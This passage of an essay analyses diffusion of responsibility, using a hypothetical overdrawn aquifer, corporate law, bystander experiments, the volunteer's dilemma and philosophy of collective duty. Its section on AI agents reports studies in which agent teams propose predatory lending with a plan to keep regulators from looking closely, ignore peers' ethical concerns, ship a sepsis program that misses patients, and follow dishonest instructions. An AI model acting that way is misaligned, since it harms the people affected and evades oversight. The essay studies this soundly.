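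If the ten boards tried to solve the problem together, they might break the law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that a belief that competition is harmful cannot justify an agreement to restrain it. Directors who agreed to cut production to protect the wells would need a better argument, or would have to get the government to impose the cut.

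### Shareholders

A shareholder has less control than the title suggests. Suppose a saver owns 500 of the company's 10 million shares through a pension. Her part of the $2 million the company earns from pumping is $100. She receives annual accounts that may mention water as a risk to the business. She can inspect internal records only for a proper purpose, and doing so takes time and usually a lawyer.

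Shareholders elect directors and vote on certain large changes, such as mergers, but have no right to run the business. In Delaware they can dissolve the company without the board's approval only if they all agree in writing.

An ordinary shareholder owes nothing to the households either. She may vote entirely in her own interest, and because her liability is limited, she normally risks only the price of her shares if the company harms somebody. If she sells in protest, the buyer takes her place.

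A shareholder can try to put a resolution to the other shareholders, but a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, lets a company leave proposals about its "ordinary business" out of the proxy materials it sends them. The rule covers proposals on matters so basic to running a company that shareholders cannot sensibly supervise them, and proposals that try to micromanage the company. Proposals on major questions of social policy can qualify for an exception.

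*Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart* (2015) shows how narrow the exception can be. Trinity, a New York church, proposed that Wal-Mart's board oversee policies on selling products that endanger public safety, such as rifles with high-capacity magazines. A federal appeals court let Wal-Mart exclude the proposal because choosing which products to sell is part of a retailer's ordinary business. During the 2025–26 season, the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most disputes of this kind, so companies had to decide for themselves which proposals they could exclude.

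A proposal that reaches the ballot may still fail badly. In 1968, a group of doctors asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm for use against people. After two years of argument with Dow and the SEC, an appeals court ruled in the doctors' favour. Dow put the proposal to its shareholders in 1971, and it received less than 3% of the votes.

Index fund managers would also have a reason to leave the pumps running, even though their funds own a slice of nearly every large company. A fund that held 5% of all ten companies would not have to worry about rivals taking the orders, because it would own part of them too. But it would collect 5% of the $20 million that the ten companies earn, while the loss fell on households that may own no shares, and its managers owe their duty to its investors.

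Funds that did act could face legal trouble. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they used their stakes in competing coal companies to push down coal output and raise prices. The funds denied it. Whoever is right, the case would make a fund manager hesitate to ask ten companies to cut back together.

### What a cautious official expects

Even if the water office had the power to halt all ten companies, the official who held it would have to decide how sure of harm she needed to be before using it. Suppose society loses 1 unit from an unnecessary halt and 50 from a failure to halt a network that then does harm. If *p* is the chance of harm, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from halting and 50*p* from waiting, so halting is better when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%.

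The official may instead count the blame she expects to receive. She expects 10 units for a wrong halt, because workers would lose their jobs, the companies would sue and everybody would know who signed the order. She expects only 2 for a missed halt, because many others could also have acted. By the same reasoning, she minimizes her expected blame by waiting until *p* is above 10/12, or about 83%.

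| What the official counts | Wrong halt | Missed halt | She halts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's losses | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Her own blame | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Her own blame, when five agencies share it for a missed halt | 10 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Society's losses plus her own blame | 11 | 52 | 17% |

When the chance of harm is 50%, waiting causes society an average loss of 25 units and halting causes a loss of half a unit, yet an official who thinks only of the blame she might face does nothing. Even an official who gives her own blame and society's losses equal weight waits until the chance of harm reaches 17%.

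This can mean a long delay. Suppose the chance of harm looks like 1% today, and new evidence doubles the odds every year. The odds would pass society's threshold after one year but the blame-averse official's only after nine. By then, if Critch is right, the network may be much harder to stop.

The calculation also assumes that people can tell a right halt from a wrong one. Often they can't, because a successful halt prevents the harm that would have shown it was justified. If the public wrongly blames her for more than one in five justified halts, she expects more than 2 units of blame for halting even when she is certain of the harm, so she does better to wait in every case.

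These numbers are invented, and the bias can run the other way. Critics often accuse drug regulators of approving medicines too slowly, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the victims of a delay. Frances Kelsey, an American official who held up the approval of thalidomide, received a presidential award in 1962. By then the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in other countries, so people could see what she had prevented.

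David Sencer had no such comparison. As head of the Centers for Disease Control, he pressed for mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. Around 45 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness, and Sencer lost his job. Halting a whole economy would be more like Sencer's case than Kelsey's, unless another economy had already been harmed because no one halted it.

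A statute could make the blame less lopsided by naming one official whose job was to prevent the overdraft, because she would find it much harder to share the blame for missing it. But to bring her threshold down to 2% by this means alone, the blame for a missed halt would have to rise from 2 units to 500. The blame for an honest mistake would therefore also have to fall.

### A remit for the total

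Nobody in the dry region has the total of 120 units in their job description.

California changed this for real groundwater in 2014, when its Sustainable Groundwater Management Act told local authorities in the most heavily used basins to form agencies that would bring each basin into balance, generally within 20 years of adopting a plan. These agencies can require meters, charge fees and limit how much each well pumps. If they fail, the state can step in. Their responsibility is defined by the boundaries of the aquifer, regardless of who holds the permits.

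Unlike an aquifer, which has boundaries, automated companies would trade across sectors and borders. No American agency is responsible for measuring their total activity, let alone reducing it.

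## Experiments on diffusion of responsibility

People can raise an alarm even when it is nobody's job. A director, an engineer at the broker or a householder with a failing well could each tell the water office that its ten permits add up to 120 units. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments in which any one of several people could act. Each person usually does less than she would alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The victim may still get as much help or more, because a larger group contains more potential helpers.

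### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping her. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it prompted the psychologists Darley and Latané to stage an emergency as an experiment. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes how they put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until his voice cut off after about two minutes. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. To get help, the student had to leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor.

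| Other listeners, as the student believed | Number of students | Reported the seizure before the line went dead | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané suggested several reasons why people are less likely to help when others are listening. The pressure to help does not focus on any one person, each would bear only part of the blame for doing nothing, and each can suppose that somebody has already gone for help. The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. But the students who believed others were listening said afterwards that this had not affected what they did. If they were wrong, asking officials whether they are waiting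 for each other may not reveal much.

The man's chance of getting help by the time the line went dead hardly changed with the number of listeners. If each of *n* listeners reports independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. This gives 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. But help came later in larger groups. The chance that he had been helped within 45 seconds was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

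These groups were small (the 31% is four students out of thirteen), but many researchers have since repeated the basic comparison. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of that size would lower the figure to about 36%.

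The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise as real more quickly. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another participant. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

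### What street cameras recorded

Laboratory studies rarely involve real violence or more than a few bystanders, so Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used surveillance footage in *Would I be Helped?* (2019). They started with 1,225 clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, and kept 219 that showed a public conflict clearly from start to finish. Trained assistants counted the bystanders and noted who tried to calm things down, for example by stepping between the people in conflict or pulling one of them away.

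At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. The odds did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

The footage does not refute the bystander effect, since about three quarters of the people present did nothing and the cameras could not show what any of them would have done alone. Philpot and colleagues also defined intervention broadly, including calming gestures, and their cameras covered city-centre streets with many bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. Earlier studies of police files or barroom fights found intervention in 11% to 74% of cases. Still, the footage gives good reason to doubt that a crowd generally leaves a victim without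 help. These bystanders could see the danger and one another, and one person could often do something useful.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a simple game, the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *N* people can choose to act, and anyone who does loses *c*. If at least one person acts, nobody loses anything else. If nobody acts, each person loses *L*, which is more than *c*. Everyone therefore wants someone to act but would prefer that someone else do it.

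Suppose that all of them reason alike and cannot talk to each other. We can then work out how often each will hold back:

1. A person who acts loses *c* for certain.
2. A person who holds back loses *L* only if the other *N* − 1 people hold back as well. If each of them does so with probability *q*, her expected loss is *L* × *q*^(*N*−1).
3. If acting cost less on average, everybody would act, and then any one of them could safely hold back. If holding back cost less, nobody would act, and then it would pay to act. So the two must cost the same, which means that *c* = *L* × *q*^(*N*−1).
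4. Each person therefore holds back with probability *q* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*N*−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*.

If acting costs a tenth of what inaction costs, the formula gives these figures:

| People who could act | Chance that a given person holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% |
| 5 | 56% | 6% |
| 10 | 77% | 8% |
| 100 | 98% | 10% |

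However large the group gets, the chance that nobody acts stays below *c*/*L*, here 10%. In a group of any size, each person expects to lose *c*, the same as if she were alone and had to act, because acting and holding back have the same expected loss.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reviews experiments on this theory and finds support for only half of it. People in larger groups do volunteer less often, but experiments typically don't find that help becomes less likely overall, presumably because people in large groups volunteer more often than the formula implies. Like the seizure study and the street footage, these results suggest that when several people could each stop a harm alone, at least one usually will, though perhaps late.

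The formula assumes that nobody stands out from the group. The game also has stable outcomes in which one particular person always acts and the others rely on her. If everybody knew the job was hers, she would expect no one else to do it, and she would act because she would lose less by acting than by suffering the harm.

All this assumes that *L* is a loss to the person who decides. A director who lives far from the dry region loses nothing when the household wells fail, unless her conscience or reputation suffers. If she would lose more than that by acting, her best choice is always to hold back. If every director is in her position, the 8% in the table becomes 100%.

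### When one volunteer is not enough

*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) studies a version of the game in which at least *k* people must volunteer. Volunteering lowers a player's payoff even if too few others join her. A volunteer makes a difference only if exactly *k* − 1 others volunteer.

The dry region is like this if the directors have to stop the pumps themselves. Two of the ten companies must stop, or four if the rest can take over some of their orders. As before, a director who acts loses a tenth of what she would lose from inaction. The table shows how likely each of the other nine must be to act before acting is worth it for her.

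| Companies that must stop | Acting is worth it for a director if each of the others acts with a probability of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 23% |
| 2 | Between 1% and 35% |
| 4 | Between 14% and 57% |
| 10 | More than 77% |

A director who expects no one else to act has the strongest reason to stop pumping when one volunteer is enough, but a reason to do nothing when four are needed, because she would bear the cost of stopping and the water level would keep falling. Inaction is then stable, so ten directors who have never seen a company stop could go on pumping for years, even though all of them would gain if any four stopped.

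The reassuring results on seizures and street fights therefore don't apply here. They would apply better to a group of officials who could each bind all ten companies with one order, because only one of them would need to act.

### Harm that pays

Unlike bystanders to a seizure, a company that earns $2 million a year by pumping profits from the harm. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) studied people who could also profit from a harm. In one condition, each participant decided alone whether to take money in exchange for a mouse being killed. In another, eight participants decided at the same moment, and all eight mice were killed if even one of them agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups of eight. An earlier working paper on this design, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech), reported that people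 were more likely to choose killing the less they believed their own choice would decide the outcome.

Most of the additional deaths in the groups result from the rule that all eight members must refuse the money for the mice to survive. Suppose that half of all people would refuse. When each decides alone, half of the mice survive. If people in groups refused at the same rate, all eight members would refuse in only one group in 256, and nearly every mouse would die. Being in a group also leads more people to agree, but this adds only slightly to the deaths.

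We also can't tell whether those extra people felt less responsible or had worked out the consequences. By the expected-harm reasoning that Kagan applies to chickens, agreeing in a group kills fewer mice on average than agreeing alone, unless each of the others refuses at least 74% of the time. People who give this as an excuse may be right about their own effect, but eight mice can still die.

### Passing the decision to someone else

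People can also avoid responsibility by letting someone else decide. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether this works in groups of four. One member could either give everybody 5 points or take 9 for herself and 9 for a partner, leaving 1 each for the other two. She could also let the partner choose. The two who stood to lose could then pay to reduce the others' earnings.

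When the first member chose the unequal split herself, most of the punishment fell on her. When she let the partner choose and he picked the same split, most of it fell on him, even though she knew he would gain from that split and she could have prevented it. People also delegated more often when punishment was possible. The earlier calculation used an invented number for the blame a cautious official expects, but this experiment supports the idea that referring a decision to someone else protects the person who refers it, even when she could have decided it herself.

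In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, there was still a human partner to punish. Nils Köbis and colleagues replaced that partner with software in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Their 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, mostly used a task in which people see a die roll and earn more for reporting a higher number. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it. Fewer than one in six were honest when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

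The goal setting resembles how managers would direct automated companies. A participant who chose profit never had to ask for a lie, just as the housebuilder's purchasing manager never asked anyone to drain an aquifer when she told her agent to find the cheapest approved supplier. Köbis and colleagues also gave plainly dishonest instructions to human and machine agents. The humans often refused, while the language models usually complied unless the researchers added specific prohibitions. These models are now old, and misreporting a die roll is a small wrong, so the exact rates probably don't apply to companies. The finding that people did more harm when the software let them avoid specifying it seems more likely to hold.

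### Do AI agents leave it to each other?

If AI agents make most of the decisions, it also matters whether they leave problems to one another. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere compared single agents with teams built from the same model (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). They gave both the same 12 tasks, in which making money conflicted with protecting people. Ten were consulting jobs modelled on cases American regulators had brought against companies, and two were software projects.

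Shen and colleagues describe on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog a job in which a regional bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable borrowers because it judged that this would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The team also included a plan to keep regulators from looking too closely.

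Some agents in the teams did raise ethical concerns by email, but other agents ignored them and left them out of later messages. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly did not consider the wider question. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 on average against 0.72 for single agents. The gap varied a lot between models. With Opus 4.5 it nearly vanished on the consulting jobs, and Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

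A gap like this could arise even if no agent relies on the others, because each sees only part of the problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked more closely at what the agents did. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case was fatal, treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because the 100 test patients included 28 cases, and catching the required 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient on average.

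Each team consisted of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Some noticed the harm and ignored it, explained it away, or treated it as another agent's problem. The table compares several arrangements with the basic team, using results averaged over five models.

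| Arrangement | Gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Part of the gain that testing, noticing and fixing account for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with one safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a shared safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. An agent with both the job and the power to do it usually acts. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably work, nor did having agents review each other's work or refer concerns to the manager. Much as the volunteer's dilemma suggests about people, eight agents that are each responsible for everything may still leave it to each other.

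The experiments did not control whether an agent tried a fix, so they cannot show that trying one caused the better results. On a second software task, a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. The safety lead alone also had uneven results, and only the combination with a document worked reliably. The evidence is also limited to Anthropic's models.

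Some other experiments have titles that mention bystanders or volunteering but test something other than diffusion of responsibility. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated colleagues had agreed on a wrong answer. On one set of problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% when two colleagues agreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. This is conformity, which could keep an agent from reporting a harm it had noticed, but the models were not waiting for someone else to act. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine models announce what they would do and then play the volunteer's dilemma in groups of three to ten. The models did not do what they had announced between 35% and 41% of the time, with no trend as the groups grew.

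Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let agents pay to discover a hazard facing another agent and post a warning. Only one agent could discover each hazard, so it could not leave the task to others. Malenfant varied that agent's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share fell slightly short of the cost, paid 69% of the time when its share equaled the cost, and always paid when its share was slightly larger. Claude Fable 5 paid 98% of the time even when its share did not cover the cost. An agent that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would not warn anyone about the wells if its own company gained nothing from the warning, however few other agents knew about them.

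Some researchers have rerun the 1968 seizure study with language models. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), agents designed to imitate people helped less often and more slowly when more bystanders were present. But the original study probably appears many times in the models' training data. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers almost 42,000 trials of classic psychology experiments, some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Its bystander test is still being planned.

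Similarity between agents may matter more than any tendency to wait. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that agents in a group generally took the same actions in the same situations, so they tended to make the same bad choices. The volunteer's dilemma formula assumes independent choices. If ten people each independently hold back 77% of the time, nobody acts in 8% of cases. If ten copies of one model each held back 77% of the time but always made the same choice, nobody would act in 77% of cases. The companies in the gravel order might use different models and would certainly have different instructions, so their figure would lie between the two.

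### From a seizure to a falling water table

Even a sudden seizure was hard to interpret. Of the 65 students who filled in a checklist afterwards, 26 had not known exactly what was happening and 20 had suspected a fake. A water table that falls a little each year is harder to interpret and causes little alarm. Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect is strongest when people see little danger, so it should be strong here too, although this is an inference from experiments in which every emergency was over within minutes.

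Extra time did not help the students, though it could help people who would have 20 years to notice and act. Students who had not reported the seizure within three minutes never did, though they had six. A person who has explained to herself why she need not act may find it harder to start later, because starting would raise the question of why she waited.

Unlike directors and officials, the students could not talk to one another, and Darley and Latané thought that talking might have counteracted the effect. When a harm is slow, talking could lead officials and directors to a plan, or it could reassure them if they find that nobody else is worried.

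The students also gave up very little by helping. They had only to walk down a corridor, and no one paid them to stay in their rooms. Stopping the pumps would cost a company $2 million a year, and its directors might lose their jobs. The mouse experiment is a better guide to that choice than the seizure experiment because its participants gave up money, although only a small sum.

Darley and Latané distinguished between stepping in directly in an emergency, which may take skill or strength, and reporting it to someone qualified to deal with it. The students in their experiment only had to report the emergency, and every student who left her room found an assistant sitting at the end of the corridor. An engineer who reported the falling water table, by contrast, would reach a clerk whose job was to check permits one at a time.

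## Can an unorganised group have a duty to stop the system?

When a fire is too big for one person to put out, the duty usually belongs to a fire department. If the department fails, we may blame its chief for running it badly. But *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) points out that we can't blame her for the burning house as we would blame a bystander who had everything needed to save it. The aquifer has no such department. The ten companies could end the overdraft tomorrow if they acted together, so perhaps the duty belongs to them as a group.

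### Why a company can have duties and a market cannot

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that companies are agents because they have an internal decision structure. Hormio describes this structure as a set of rules about procedures and policies and a chart of who answers to whom. These turn a vote by Ana, Bruno and Carla into the quarry's decision, which an operator carries out by turning off a pump. The company also outlasts its members. If all three directors resigned, their successors would take over the same permit and duties.

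Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more abstract test for agency in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has a picture of how things are, an aim for how they should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. It must also be minimally rational and independent. The quarry meets this test because it records what it pumps, aims at a profit, and adds a pump when its existing pumps can't keep up with orders.

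The ten companies together don't pass, because nobody keeps track of the total. Each board aims at its own company's profit, which often means selling to the other nine, and no one can turn an opinion about the aquifer into an instruction to all ten.

Collins (2019) argues in *The Tripartite Model* that a group can have duties only if it has a way of deciding that can take moral considerations into account. This market has no point at which a household's complaint could count as a reason to lower the total. Critch's comparison of competitive pressure to a control loop may suggest that a market behaves a little like an agent, but a thermostat also corrects departures from a target without having duties.

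Stephanie Collins sorts groups into three types and holds that only the first, collectives, can have duties of their own. A collective has a shared way of making decisions, which can be as simple as three friends talking over what to have for lunch. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Any other set of people is a combination. Bankers are a combination because each may care only about saving her own bank, and the ten companies are one for the same reason. The households are closer to a coalition, since they all depend on the same water level staying up.

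Collins thinks that companies that fix prices together can form a collective. Oddly, this means that if the ten boards met in secret to limit the output of gravel, they would become a group that can owe the households something at the same moment they broke competition law.

According to Gendreau's (2020) review of Collins's *Group Duties*, a group can have duties only if at least one member can use her role to attend to moral considerations. A company run by AI agents would therefore qualify as long as it had a director who could raise the subject of the wells and vote on it. The boards in Critch's version, which told their AI chief executives to stop asking, probably still qualify if they can take that instruction back.

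Some philosophers doubt that even companies can be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes Jan Narveson's view that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. If he is right, the quarry's duties are really its directors' duties, and a market is even less likely to have any.

### Strangers who could have organised

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that an unorganised group can be responsible for what its members fail to do together. In one of her examples, three pedestrians find a man trapped under a collapsed building. It takes all three to move the beams, they can't agree which beam to move first, and he dies. Held thinks that when any reasonable person could see that the group should act, the group is responsible for "failing to turn itself into an organized group" (quoted in Giubilini and Levy, 2018, *What in the World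 Is Collective Responsibility?*). Every member then shares the responsibility, though perhaps in different proportions.

The dry region raises the same problem as the beams. Once somebody adds up the permits, any director can see that the total must fall by 20 units, but not whose units should go. Every company could cut 2, the newest permits could go first, or the households could pay two companies to close. Held's argument would make the boards responsible for not setting up a way to choose.

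But Held also requires people to be aware of what they are doing. Schmid repeats her example of a visitor who rings a doorbell without knowing that someone has wired it to a bomb, and who is therefore not responsible for the deaths. Until somebody adds up the ten permits, the directors are arguably in the same position. In Critch's story, everyone sees the need for a halt only once a halt has become ruinous, so the duty Held describes would begin too late. Somebody has to make the need obvious earlier, but Held does not assign that job to anyone.

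The pedestrians also had nothing to lose by cooperating. Schmid discusses a case by Sara Rachel Chant that is closer to a market. Three people hold each other at gunpoint while a child nearby dies of thirst. The last sips from all three flasks would save the child, but anyone who lowers his gun could get somebody shot. Chant concludes that the three are together responsible for the death, although none of them is individually. The directors have less of an excuse, because they can talk before any of them takes a risk, and they can ask for an order that binds all ten companies on the same day.

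Giubilini and Levy think the word "collective" adds nothing to Held's argument. Suppose one pedestrian had begged the others to cooperate and they had ignored her. She did her part, so she is not in the group that failed. If we remove everyone like her, we are left with individuals who each failed to contribute. Each of them is responsible, and there is nothing further for the group to be responsible for.

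Schmid answers with the example of a subway passenger who sees a man beating someone up and is not strong enough to stop him alone. She asks the other passengers to help, and they look away. She is not to blame, but Schmid argues that she still belongs to the group that failed, because the others should have acted *with* her.

Giubilini and Levy seem to have the stronger argument about blame. If Ana rang the other nine boards and they all refused, we could simply blame those boards, and saying that the ten companies were jointly at fault would add little. But Giubilini and Levy limit their argument to blame for the past. Schmid's point matters for the duty to act, because a fair plan to get down to 100 units would still involve Ana's company after the others had refused.

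### A duty to build something that can act

Collins agrees that the ten companies have no duty as a group. A duty is something its bearer takes into account when deciding what to do, and a combination of companies doesn't decide anything. Ana can't have a duty to bring the total down to 100 either, because she is unable to do it. But *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) argues that individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming a collective. Once the collective exists, it has the duty that none of them could have had alone.

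In her later book, a similar duty applies when no other group is better placed to meet the need. As Gendreau reports it, each person must then respond to the others with a view to producing the result or to forming a collective that can. For Ana, this would work roughly as follows:

1. She looks for an existing body that could cut the total. The water office comes closest, but it can't bind ten companies at once.
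2. She supports giving it that power, and tells the other boards that her company will accept a cap that binds all ten.
3. When the office has the power, it also has the duty to bring 120 down to 100. Ana's own duty is then to keep her company within its limit.

Her offer in step 2 is much cheaper than stopping alone. Her company loses nothing while the others refuse, and loses about $330,000 a year if the cap takes effect. It would do better still if the cap bound only the other nine, so the companies will probably lobby for exemptions.

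Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, thinks Collins asks for too much organisation. He imagines strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. One wades in, others follow, and they form a human chain and save him without agreeing on a way to make decisions. It seems natural to say that they had a duty to rescue him. On Björnsson's account, a group has an obligation if the result is morally important and its members would bring it about if they cared as much as morality demands. The ten companies might well have a duty on this view, since ten boards that cared enough about the households would find a way to cut.

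This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems. A human chain works because everyone can see the swimmer and the next person's hand, and the rescue is over in minutes. But a limit of 100 units has to last for decades, and no director can see her rivals' meters. Even if ten boards cared as much as Björnsson asks, they would still need someone to read the meters.

### Who should act first

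The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was less interested in whether the group itself has a duty than in what each participant should do. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) starts from clothing factories with terrible working conditions. Much like the order for gravel, an American department store's order goes through an importer to an exporter in the Philippines, who uses a contractor. The contractor divides the work among small factories, some of which send it on to people's homes.

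Young accepts that a manager who breaks labour law deserves punishment. This judgement fits the "liability model", which separates the people at fault from everybody else. That model doesn't cover people who follow normal rules and still help to keep the system going. Under her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame. They can meet this responsibility only by joining with others.

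Their shares are not equal. The full version of the essay, published under the same title (Young 2006), gives four considerations: power over the process, privilege (how much someone gains from it), interest in changing it, and collective ability (access to an existing organisation).

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in a cap | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water office | Holds all ten permits, but can't bind all ten companies | None | Its work is water | Staff, records, contact with lawmakers |
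| Each company's board | 12 of the 120 units | $2 million a year | Small | The company, perhaps a trade association |
| Housebuilder and other customers | Can change suppliers | Cheaper gravel | Small | Purchasing departments |
| Households | Votes and complaints | None | $100 million | None yet |

Together with Held's and Collins's arguments, this suggests an order:

1. The head of the water office adds up the permits and publishes the total beside the 100 units that nature replaces. The office has all ten files, the work takes an afternoon, and it makes the need obvious.
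2. The households form an association and ask the legislature to let the office cap the total. They have the most to lose, and they already share a goal.
3. The boards disclose what they pump and say they would accept a cap. American competition law generally lets rivals petition the government together for a rule, even one they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves.
4. The customers back the cap. Boycotting one quarry would mostly send the orders to another. Young makes the same point about clothing, where two new factories are likely to open for each one that shuts.

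Elizabeth Cripps ranks duties differently in her work on climate change, which Hormio summarises. The main burden falls on polluters. People able to help come next, and must also do the polluters' share if the polluters don't act. Her ranking concerns who should bear the cost, and in the dry region the companies should bear most of it. But they are a poor choice to start the process, because they keep earning money until it starts.

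A production web has no equivalent of the water office, which had all the files. Hormio describes Toni Erskine's proposal for a similar gap in climate policy, in which countries that can't achieve much alone would form an informal "coalition of the obligated" and work through it while they strengthen the existing international bodies. For a production web, the countries where the companies are registered could begin by pooling their records to find out what the whole network consumes. Any country that then imposed limits alone might lose companies to a laxer one, as happens in Critch's story, so each would have reason to make its offer conditional on the others joining, as Ana did.

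### When everyone has the duty

If everyone connected to a harm has a duty to help end it, each person can leave the work to the others. Rettig argues in *Complex Collective Duties & Action-Guidance* that such duties, like a universal duty to end global poverty, don't guide action. They fall on a huge number of unorganised people who would have to do many different things, and it isn't clear who should do what.

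"Stop the production web" clearly has this defect, but "Publish the sum of the ten permits" doesn't, because it tells one office what to do. If the office did nothing, a single volunteer, such as a householder or a journalist, could ask for the permits and do the sum. As with the AI programmers and their safety lead, a duty that everyone shares is most useful when it quickly becomes a duty to put someone in charge.

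People may also expect the others to refuse. Hormio reports an argument by Alexander Dietz that a member of a group has a reason to do her part only if the others are doing theirs. Aas, however, argues in *Distributing Collective Obligation* that reasonably believing the others won't do their part is not a good enough excuse. Björnsson describes a case in which three people could save a swimmer together, but two of them would refuse whatever the third did. He thinks the third has no duty even to signal that she is willing.

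That seems right if the refusal is certain. But Ana can find out by ringing nine boards, which would take her a morning. If they all refuse, she has no further reason to ring them, but she can still go to the legislature, which doesn't need their agreement.

### Asking people who depend on the network to pay

Young includes the victims among those who share responsibility. Garment workers have the strongest interest in better conditions and know the most about them, although she adds that where employers suppress unions, workers need outside support. In the dry region, sharing responsibility seems fair to the households, who would give up a few evenings, but much less fair to the quarry's night operator, who needs her wages. In Critch's story, whole populations depend on the companies to survive, so a duty to help shut the web down could require them to go hungry.

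Cripps argues that people who can prevent serious suffering must cooperate to do so if this would not significantly burden any of them, and that polluters should cut back where they can do so without losing a fundamental interest. Food and a wage that pays the rent are fundamental interests, so by this standard people who depend on the network need not accept a halt that takes these away.

Members of an unorganised group can still have a duty to help create a body with the power to halt the system, because voting or signing a petition is a very small burden. The harm done by using that power depends on when the body uses it. Cutting each quarry's pumping by a sixth now need not put the night operator out of work. After twenty years of growth, when the region's towns live off the quarries, the same official might have to close several of them. The objection is therefore weak against an early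 halt but strong against a late one. If the halt does come late, the owners who gained from the delay should support the people it puts out of work.

Young concedes that working on every injustice we are connected to is too much to ask of most of us. Someone who buys one house built with the quarry's gravel may have no duty to protect the aquifer beyond voting. Ana has a greater duty because she sits on a board and has only one aquifer to worry about. But if she and the other directors ignored the published total, and the households' petition failed, each of their companies would still earn $2 million a year.

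## Making companies and owners pay for harm

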